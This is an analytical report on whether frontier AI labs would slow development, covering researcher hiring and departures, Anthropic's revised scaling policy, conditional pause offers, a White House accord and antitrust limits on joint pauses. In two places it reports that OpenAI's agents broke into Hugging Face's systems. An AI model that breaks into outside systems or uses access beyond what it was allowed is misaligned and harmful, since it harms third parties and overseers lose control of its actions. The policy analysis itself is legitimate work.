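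Scrutiny would matter more if it came with rules. Siegler mentions a White House plan from August to vet frontier models before wide release. If such vetting applied only to models more capable than any already on the market, the first lab to pass a stalled leader would have to wait for approval, while labs that only matched the leader could release at once. That would give a follower a commercial reason to match the leader rather than pass it.

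## How does competition for researchers affect pace?

A lab that slows down risks losing researchers to labs that don't, and fear of that loss may keep it from slowing down. Some researchers would rather work somewhere cautious, and in 2026 a few left leading labs because they considered those labs reckless. Strong models, computing power and money still seem to attract more people than caution does.

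### How a slowdown can cost a lab its staff

The people who improve frontier models mostly want to keep doing that work. They need strong models and a lot of compute for experiments, and they build their careers on visible results. A lab that stops its large training runs has less of these to offer them, while a rival that is still training can offer them the same work they were doing before their lab stopped.

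A pause also makes it harder for a leading lab to keep its senior researchers because they are paid largely in shares, which lose value if the pause worries investors. Suppose a researcher would receive shares worth $10 million by staying, and a pause lowers their value to $8 million. A trailing lab could then hire that researcher with an offer of $9 million, which would have failed before the pause.

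A researcher who joins a rival weakens one lab and strengthens another. If two labs have 200 key researchers each and 20 move from one to the other, the first ends up with 18% fewer than the second. If the same 20 leave the industry instead, the first ends up with 10% fewer, and the industry has fewer people advancing AI.

Managers can foresee that researchers might leave, so the risk may deter a slowdown even if nobody has threatened to go. The benefit of waiting can be small even before accounting for departures. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader gains only about 7% by waiting for a follower that then cooperates.

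If one leading lab pauses, its researchers can move to another. If all three pause, Meta and xAI become the obvious destinations, since the Chinese labs pay less. A joint pause therefore protects the leaders from losing researchers to each other, but it may send more people to American labs behind the frontier.

People disagree about where the staff would go after a complete shutdown. Some expect them to scatter among start-ups that lack the leadership or money to build frontier models. Others reply that investors have put billions into much weaker ventures.

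A lab could design its pause to lose fewer researchers. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a lab stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, but move the staff to safety research and products instead of firing them. The lab would resume training if its pause didn't lead others to pause. Researchers who may return to their old work within months have less reason to leave than those whose project has ended. But people who enjoy training large models may not want to work on safety or products.

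### Meta's hiring spree

Meta tried to reach the frontier by recruiting researchers. On 30 June 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, a new group, and named eleven recruits, seven of them from OpenAI. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, responded that only a few senior people got offers on that scale. Curi (2026) writes in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the year's competition for talent pushed pay packages for the most elite researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars.

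Even at those prices, a company that can afford the chips can also afford the researchers, who cost far less. Fifty people at $100 million each would cost $5 billion, and Meta has been spending hundreds of billions on AI.

Keeping researchers is harder than recruiting them. Two of Meta's recruits went back to OpenAI after less than a month. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, although it spared the team that included most of its expensive new hires.

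The reorganised group released Muse Spark in April 2026, about nine months after Zuckerberg's announcement, and by September Meta was a little under three months behind the leaders. It's hard to say how much of that progress came from the new researchers, because Meta was also buying huge numbers of chips. But Meta rebuilt its research team in one summer, while the leaders were moving at full speed. The same offers would presumably attract more researchers from a lab that had stopped.

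### Do researchers prefer a cautious lab?

Figures that the venture capital firm SignalFire published in 2025, shortly before Meta's hiring spree, suggest that caution may help a lab attract and keep staff. Two years after joining, 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there, against 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way.

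Anthropic had a reputation for caution at the time, but it also had some of the best models for programming and a fast-rising valuation. The figures don't show which of these attracted researchers. A lab that paused would keep its reputation for caution, but its models might fall behind and its valuation might stop rising.

The best-known moves of 2026 were from one leading lab to another. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* that two senior researchers left Google in the same week in June. Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, known for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Google's models slipped in the rankings between April and July, but two departures in June can hardly have caused that. If there is a connection, the researchers more likely left because Google had begun to slip. Google still counts as a leading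 lab in late 2026, so a lab can lose famous researchers without losing its place for long.

### Leaving over safety

Jacob Coxon, whose job was to make models more capable and autonomous, worked at OpenAI from 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026, according to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary on New York Magazine's interviews with eight former lab employees. In September he left the industry, accusing both companies of "playing with our lives" (BNN Bloomberg, *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, 2026).

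Coxon gave up his first Anthropic shares by quitting two months before he would have received them, Axios reports, though he still had shares in OpenAI. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the pressure to race would lead labs to cut corners.

Coxon's case gives some reason to doubt that worried researchers will gather at the most careful lab. He had already moved to the lab with the stronger reputation for safety, and four months later he thought neither company was acting responsibly. 不懂经 writes that the eight people New York Magazine interviewed knew about the dangers when they joined but later lost trust in the companies' leaders. A lab that slowed down might win back some of that trust, but no leading lab has paused for long enough to test this.

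David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks after Coxon resigned. He had written the safety reports for 12 launches over three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that the company's culture was broken. His central complaint, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), was that OpenAI finds problems by trial and error. He wrote that this guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

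These departures probably did little to slow either lab directly. Coxon was one researcher among many, and OpenAI can train models just as fast without the man who wrote its safety reports. Coxon's post, however, drew more than 115 million views within about a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making models do what people intend) at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

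### Bengio's call, and the case for staying

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, asked safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough. He rejects the claim that a company or country has to win the race because its rivals would be worse, but concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He is also recruiting for his nonprofit, LawZero, which has just won more than $200 million from the governments of Canada and Germany to build safer AI. He writes that it lacks time and people.

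A common argument for staying at an AI lab is that if careful people leave, less careful ones will run it. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says that many safety researchers feel trapped by this argument because they may take part in enormous harm if they stay. Benton left in late August for the evaluator METR.

The blogger Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness") defends staying at AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander wants a global pause but doubts it will happen. If it doesn't, Alexander thinks the best remaining chance is for safety-minded companies to be ahead when AI becomes truly dangerous, and to use their lead to make it safe. Losing their most careful staff would make that harder.

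The reply is strongest when a lab can easily replace the people who quit. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 of a lab's 1,000 researchers favour slowing down and half of them quit. The share who favour slowing down falls from 30% to about 18%. If the lab then fills the 150 places and only one in ten of the new hires favours slowing down, the share falls below 17%, and the lab is as fast as before and less cautious. But if the people who quit were among the few who know how to manage a frontier training run, the lab can't replace them quickly and has to slow down. So the reply is stronger for safety staff like Robinson than for capability researchers like Coxon.

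Bengio's call could also help the followers. Safety-minded researchers are probably most common at labs that recruited them with promises of safety, especially Anthropic. If they all resigned, Anthropic would lose more than xAI, and xAI would narrow the gap without hiring anyone. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, also opposes resignations and unilateral pauses, using the common argument that leaders can take precautions only if they keep their lead. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post and advertised jobs in it, though Decker says his views are independent of the company.

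Mowshowitz accepts that extreme versions of the quitting strategy could do harm without a global pause. He expects reasonable versions to help even then, though he isn't sure, and thinks public resignations clearly work as an alarm. The response to Coxon supports him on the alarm. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Alexander's plan for a different reason in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He thinks that accelerating to keep the good side ahead is in practice the same as openly trying to dominate. A trailing lab that watched a "careful" leader accelerate would also struggle to tell the two apart.

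### What staff can change from inside

Alexander's case depends on careful employees having some influence over what their lab does, and Curi reports that they have a good deal. Researchers at OpenAI say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, and it recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Greg Brockman, its president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers, whereas the usual worry is that a lab that slows down will lose them.

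These victories concern lobbying and donations, though, and none is known to have delayed a model. OpenAI's partial pause in August came after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also limits what it will tolerate from employees, and at the start of October it fired three for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

Curi's examples all come from leading labs, and it is less clear whether staff at a follower would push for a slowdown. Meta's researchers ought to have leverage, because Meta paid so much to hire them. But a company that recruits mainly with money is likely to attract people who care a lot about money. Klaric (2026), in *The Pulse*, describes a culture at Meta that has "turned mercenary", with low morale after its leaders planned to shrink teams by 60% and Zuckerberg changed his mind. Klaric is describing the wider company,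 so the small group that trains its best models may be different.

### What hiring reveals about a follower

A follower's hiring is better evidence of its plans than an announcement that it supports restraint, which costs nothing. Hiring fifty specialists in large training runs is expensive and makes sense mainly for a company that means to use them. The hiring also tends to come well before the model. Meta's new group was public knowledge nine months before Muse Spark, so a leader considering a pause in the summer of 2025 had early warning that Meta didn't intend to stay behind.

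Outsiders can watch several things, all of them imperfect.

| What to watch | What would suggest a race | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements | Many openings in model training and AI chips | Labs approach the best researchers privately, and old advertisements stay online |
| Headcount | Rapid growth | The new staff may work in sales or support |
| Research and product roles | People moving from products to research | Job titles are vague, and many engineers do both |
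| Senior recruits | Several people from a leader's training team | The follower may want them for safety work |

Headcount is probably the worst of these indicators. *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that OpenAI grew from about 1,000 to 3,000 employees in the year after May 2024. That figure shows rapid growth but gives little indication of what the company was expanding into. In the same year, some of its staff built Codex, its programming assistant, in a seven-week sprint, which is too short for a change in hiring to give much warning.

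Headcount would have been a misleading guide to Meta's progress in 2026. *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* (Orosz, 2026) describes an upheaval that began around April, and Orosz's newsletter reported that Meta had forced engineers to label data ahead of layoffs. Meta was closing in on the leaders during those months, although from outside it could have looked like a company in retreat. Engineers who label data may be helping to train the next model, even if the company still lists them under products.

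Automation will make headcount even less informative. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". A follower with enough chips could expand its research by running more copies of such a system, without hiring more researchers.

Hiring can help a leader judge whether a follower is racing. Suppose the leader thinks a follower is equally likely to be racing or holding back. If 80% of racing followers would hire visibly for large training runs, and 40% of restrained ones would too because they are growing anyway, then seeing such hiring raises the leader's estimate of the chance of a race from 50% to 67%. Seeing none lowers it to 25%. Now suppose automation removes the need for extra hiring at half of the racing followers that would have hired visibly, so that only 40% of racing followers do. Both kinds of follower would then hire visibly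 at the same rate, and the leader's estimate would stay at 50% whether or not it saw hiring.

Resignations are also a patchy source. 不懂经 notes that companies may make departing staff choose between keeping their shares and being free to criticise, so some of the people who know most about a lab's plans leave quietly. Hiring figures don't show how much compute a follower has, or whether it is copying the leader's models.

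### Did researchers leave OpenAI when it slowed?

OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026 provides little public evidence on whether a slowdown drives researchers away. OpenAI hasn't published how many of its researchers left in those weeks, so a few could easily have moved to rivals unnoticed. The best-documented departures around that time were Benton's and Coxon's, but both left Anthropic, and neither joined a competing lab.

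Even a complete count would be weak evidence about a longer pause. OpenAI had stopped only part of its frontier work, and in early September it released GPT-6 Astra, which Axios reports people are calling a "generational leap". Its researchers still had strong models and visible results, and anyone waiting for shares to vest had a reason to stay a few more months. Recruiters at Meta or xAI would have had a much easier time if the pause had lasted a year.

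## Would the other leading labs slow down too?

None of the three leading labs has publicly promised to slow down just because another does. Anthropic has come closest, by offering to slow down if its rivals verifiably do the same, but nobody has yet built a way to verify that. OpenAI's leaders say the industry needs to pace itself, and Google's have been less specific.

### Anthropic drops its unilateral pause

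Until February 2026, Anthropic had a commitment to pause that didn't depend on what its rivals did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, matched each level of capability with a set of safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company was to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

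Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed that commitment. Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the paused lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

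In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also blamed unclear tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could build alone. Its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high, and by the time longer laboratory studies finished, stronger models had appeared. On security, the think tank RAND had judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers isn't currently possible.

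Unclear tests and missing safeguards would normally be reasons to pause for longer. They count against a promise to pause only because a long pause hurts the lab that pauses, and competition from rivals is a large part of the reason. An Anthropic executive told TIME more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

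Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now trust no lab's safety commitments. That is a problem for any later offer to slow down, because such an offer influences rivals only if they believe it. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but it has given up the obligation to pause, which other labs could have relied on.

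### Promises that depend on rivals

A conditional commitment is a promise to slow down only if named rivals verifiably do the same. Anthropic's new policy contains a looser commitment in an appendix about competitors. Anthropic's duties under the appendix depend on how far ahead it is and how safe its rivals are, not on whether they have slowed down. These duties apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines roughly as models that could double the pace of AI progress seen between 2018 and 2024.

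If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also promises to try to match a rival's safeguard if it is better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost, but not necessarily to delay a model for it.

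These promises leave a large gap, because a single careless trailing lab is enough to release Anthropic from its duty to delay. Suppose OpenAI and Google have excellent safeguards, but xAI is about to finish a highly capable model without them. Anthropic then has no duty to delay, because it doesn't have a clear lead and not all its competitors are safe.

Anthropic's promise for when it is ahead is also limited in time. If it were three months ahead and considered anything over a month significant, it would wait at most two months for a rival that kept developing at the same pace. It would also need clear evidence about rivals' unreleased models, which is hard to get. Anthropic concedes that it will often have too little information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement, which nobody else has to agree with.

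In June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on AI systems that could design their own successors. It wrote there that it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers "at or near the frontier" verifiably did so too. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes Anthropic's condition. Labs would first need systems that could confirm that others around the world had really slowed down and that nobody was secretly using the slowdown to jump ahead.

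Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes further requirements: well-resourced labs in several countries would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and the agreement would have to settle what starts and ends the pause and who rules on disputes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls such an agreement an extremely complex form of arms control and argues that the race can't slow down.

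It isn't clear which labs count as near the frontier. OpenAI and Google certainly do, and Meta and xAI probably do. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek was about eight months behind, but a pause that has to cover several countries can hardly leave out China.

The odds of a joint slowdown depend heavily on how many labs have to join. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has an 80% chance of joining, whatever the others decide. The chance that all three leading labs join would then be 51%. It would fall to 33% if Meta and xAI also had to join, and to 17% if DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai did too. Real labs would be more willing to join if others had, so the true odds shouldn't fall as steeply. But requiring fewer labs to join leaves more of them free to catch up.

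Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seemed to settle on a narrower starting group in September. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had asked for mandatory outside testing and government power to block dangerous releases, but it included no pledge to slow development. On 12 September he wrote that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, lists his three steps: companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would then try to bring in authoritarian ones.

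American labs could take the first two steps without waiting for China, so this plan is easier to start than the one in June. It still doesn't commit Anthropic to going first.

### What OpenAI and Google have offered

Sam Altman said in July that he had talked to White House officials about "the need to pace it as the models get more capable", Axios reports. He thought pacing was in everyone's interest. He didn't name a capability that should trigger it, or say what OpenAI would do if Anthropic or Google slowed first.

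Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in September. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios. That is a reason to slow down regardless of what rivals do. But "much longer" doesn't specify when, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier.

OpenAI has made one promise that doesn't depend on its rivals. It has pledged to pause development if risk reaches the level its safety rules define as "critical", until it can build better controls. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face break-in might have crossed that line, though OpenAI hadn't confirmed whether it had. The company paused part of its frontier work that summer, but outsiders can't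 easily tell whether it did so to keep this promise or made a separate decision.

But in the April 2025 version of the same rules, called the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It says it would also keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's.

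The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer. Google writes that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

These clauses allow the leaders to loosen their safeguards when a follower is careless. If Anthropic paused and xAI then released an equally strong model without safeguards, OpenAI could cite that release as grounds for loosening its own safeguards. OpenAI's conditions make this harder, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

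Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has mostly made only brief public remarks about a slowdown. Semafor reports that early in the year he and Amodei suggested that no company could slow down alone unless regulators took some action. In September, Amodei's counterparts at OpenAI, xAI and Google joined his call for a slowdown, according to *Hey Dario* (2026), a Washington Free Beacon editorial hostile to all of them. Google could probably afford a slowdown more easily than the other two because it earns most of its money elsewhere, so it is harder to explain its lack of a specific offer by financial need.

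The main promises to pause or slow compare as follows.

| Promise | Trigger | Whose conduct counts | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's old pause, dropped in February 2026 | Its models outrun its safeguards | Anthropic's | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's delay when ahead | A highly capable model and a clear lead | All competitors' | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's delay to match safer rivals | Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | All competitors' | Anthropic |
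| Anthropic's June offer | Others verifiably slow or pause | Developers at or near the frontier, in several countries | A system nobody has built yet |
| OpenAI's "critical" pledge | A model reaches critical risk without adequate controls | OpenAI's | OpenAI |

Only the June offer would have a leading lab respond to another lab's slowdown, and it has the hardest condition to meet.

Even if all three labs made the June offer, they could keep racing without breaking it, because each would be promising to slow only after the others had. To avoid that, somebody would have to set a date for all of them to stop, or one lab would have to stop first for a limited time.

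### The staff statement of July

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about AI speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that tools for pacing the whole frontier are lacking. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

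akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from the first day, has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Willison later gives the total as 1,324. The signatories came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and also from Microsoft, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026). They included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

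Given who signed it, the statement is good evidence that senior people at all three leading labs want the option of a joint slowdown. It is poor evidence that they want to use that option now, because a researcher who wants to stop this year and one who wants the means to stop in 2030 could both have signed. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

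In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), some state lawmakers called on the labs to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves immediately, with third parties able to verify it. They also wanted government action, but didn't think the labs needed to wait for Washington.

### The White House accord

Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The signatories thus include all three leading labs and both of the main American followers.

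They agreed to four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that they don't break into outside systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
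- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord sets no limit on how fast they may develop models and no penalty for a company that ignores it, though it leaves open turning the measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

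The accord overlaps most with the first of Amodei's three steps, outside evaluators. An auditor who already works inside a lab might later be able to confirm a slowdown there. But the accord asks auditors to check whether safety controls work. To confirm a slowdown, they would also have to see how much computing power goes into training and research, and the companies haven't agreed to show them that. The accord also doesn't reduce the reward for getting ahead.

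### Can one lab slow down alone?

When people at the labs say that no company can slow down alone, they may mean that doing so would ruin the company or that it would achieve nothing. The evidence that a short slowdown would ruin a company is weak. OpenAI released a major model in early September despite its partial pause in the summer, and in Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader loses little by waiting even if the follower never slows. A year-long slowdown would be riskier. Anthropic's investors are counting on steep growth, and a long pause would give its researchers more reason to leave.

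A lone slowdown would probably achieve little. The three leading labs are close together, so if one stopped, the other two would advance the frontier with almost no delay. The paused lab would risk fewer accidents of its own, but the dangers that come with new capabilities would arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise. In a passage Felstead quotes, Anthropic wrote in June that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that the world lacks.

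That argument leaves out how one lab's example could influence the others. Felstead recalls that in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking all labs to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, and no lab paused. This is a good reason to doubt that appeals work, but it doesn't show what the other labs would do if a leading lab stopped, because none did.

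Critics say the labs could just stop. Each controls its own computers, and leaders at all three have endorsed a slower pace. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, doubts that the companies mean what they say. He wrote on X that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in several states, Axios reports. The criticism is fair, because audits are close to what the labs say they need before they can slow down, though OpenAI has also backed an auditing bill in California.

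The labs reply that stopping would hand the lead to somebody less careful. The Trump administration makes the same argument about China. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "because the Chinese won't pause."

The worry about less careful rivals is a stronger objection to one lab pausing alone than to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google pausing together. If all three stopped on the same day, none would lose ground to another leader, and their nearest rivals would be Meta and xAI, which were two or three months behind in the summer. A joint pause of six weeks would probably not weaken the leaders' position much. They could lose first place in a joint pause of six months, unless the followers joined or slowed down because they had nothing to copy. The worry is therefore a reasonable objection to a long pause without the followers, but a poor one to a short pause by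 the leaders.

A leader could test its peers with the kind of temporary pause that Irving proposes. It would stop alone for six weeks and resume unless they joined, which would show whether peers that support pacing would slow down themselves. None of the three has tried a pause that it said would depend on its peers' response.

### Would an agreement be legal?

If the leaders wanted to stop on the same day, they would normally talk about it first, and American antitrust law makes that risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat some kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever the justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors not to develop or release products.

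Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, shows how the danger depends on the design. He uses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett as an example. If a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models until everyone meets a safety threshold.

| Design | Legal risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
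| Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low | There is no agreement |
| Each lab signs a contract with the same auditor, who triggers pauses | Intermediate | One lab's failed test still holds back another lab's products |
| The labs sign a pausing agreement with each other | High | A court may see a plain limit on output |

Commitment, notification, verification and consequences for cheating would make a pause work, and they would also prove in court that an agreement existed.

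Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be an acceptable defence. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an association of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding because it said price competition would endanger the public. The court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside the deal. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and class actions.

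The first lawsuit came on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The subscribers will need to prove an agreement to win, and four executives who praise the same idea in public haven't necessarily made one. The suit may still discourage the labs from stating their conditions for slowing down, since "we will slow if you do" can look like an invitation to agree.

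Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) took a middle position, opposing a formal exemption but welcoming guidance from regulators. Felstead also warns against a general exemption, because companies could use it as cover for ordinary collusion. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and he would like them to explain when courts should judge a pause by the rule of reason.

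Guidance would probably be enough for safety talks, common standards and perhaps a shared auditor. It is less likely to be enough for a signed agreement to pause, because guidance wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs like the chatbot subscribers. A law that required developers to stop at set danger levels would largely remove the antitrust problem, since a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its competitors. Felstead sees no sign that Congress is about to pass such a law.

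Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to a negotiated pause, but it doesn't explain why no leading lab has paused for long, because a lab that stops without coordinating with its rivals needs no waiver.

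## Would Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs slow down?

None of the main followers is known to have promised to slow down if a leader does. Meta's chief executive opposes anything that delays American labs. Elon Musk has backed slowing down more than once, but never in a way that would require much sacrifice from xAI. The Chinese labs have said little on the subject. All of them would gain by catching up with a leader that had slowed down, and the rules that applied to them once they reached the frontier would affect how far past it they went.

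### Meta

Meta uses its models in Facebook and Instagram and earns its money from advertising, so it could survive without the best model. But Daly reports in *The Future is for Everyone Meta* that the company told investors to expect $130 billion to $145 billion of capital spending in 2026. Its operating margin has fallen from 43% to 31%, and its free cash flow, the money left after investment, has dropped to $784 million. Daly argues that better-targeted adverts can't justify such sums, but a personal superintelligence for everyone on Earth could justify any amount.

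Mark Zuckerberg describes that goal in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay from 10 August 2026. He writes that people always want the most advanced model, so even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable". If all three leaders paused when Meta was three months behind, and Meta kept its pace, it would have a two-month advantage after five months.

Two weeks earlier, on 28 July, Zuckerberg had made a shorter version of the argument in The Wall Street Journal. Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) reports that he asked whether superintelligence would belong to a few institutions or empower everyone. According to Semafor, he was surprised that other developers' talk was "so filled with doom". The same day, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, according to The Next Web's *1,134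 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

The two men's positions conflict less than they seem to, because the signatories didn't ask for a slowdown now. Zhao could sign and still train models at full speed. But Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies, while Zuckerberg spent the day attacking the worries behind it. He controls Meta as its founder, so its decision would depend on his view. Zhao's signature is very weak evidence that Meta would join a slowdown.

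Zuckerberg's main fear is that one company, government or AI will have superintelligence to itself, and his remedy is many strong models that keep each other in check. Platformer objects that this turns safety into a question of who holds power and neglects whether anyone can control the systems. Zuckerberg's argument also allows Meta to present overtaking a paused leader as a service to the world. He writes that the most dangerous scenario is one in which leading labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves, and a leader that withheld a strong model as a precaution would look much the same to Meta.

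The essay leaves some room for slowing down. Zuckerberg accepts that taking more time over new risks may be safer if American labs extend their lead over foreign ones beyond a few months. Most recent estimates put the Chinese labs four to nine months behind, so that condition may already be nearly met. His case for letting AI improve itself is also largely defensive. He imagines a system that finds a way to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power, and so could outweigh all others combined. If Meta could confirm that its rivals had stopped such work, it would have less reason to continue. Without that confirmation, his argument favours continuing, and he warns that delaying American releases by even a month could make the country lose its lead.

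Meta's formal commitments depend on its own assessment of risk and don't mention matching a rival's slowdown. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated in April, covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. If developing a model further could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, Meta will continue only once its safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". If the danger would come only from releasing the model, Meta needs the safeguards in place before then.

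Meta's framework puts a model in the highest risk category if releasing it could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and Meta can't reduce that risk. If a leader's public model already creates the same danger, Meta's model arguably doesn't uniquely enable it, so this test should rarely apply while Meta is catching up. Meta would still need safeguards before releasing a dangerous model. The test becomes more demanding once Meta is ahead, because its model may then be the only one with the dangerous ability.

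Meta's AI chief or its director of alignment and risk decides whether a model passes. Zuckerberg has also given the company's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). That power could delay a launch, but it doesn't cover how fast Meta trains the next model.

### xAI

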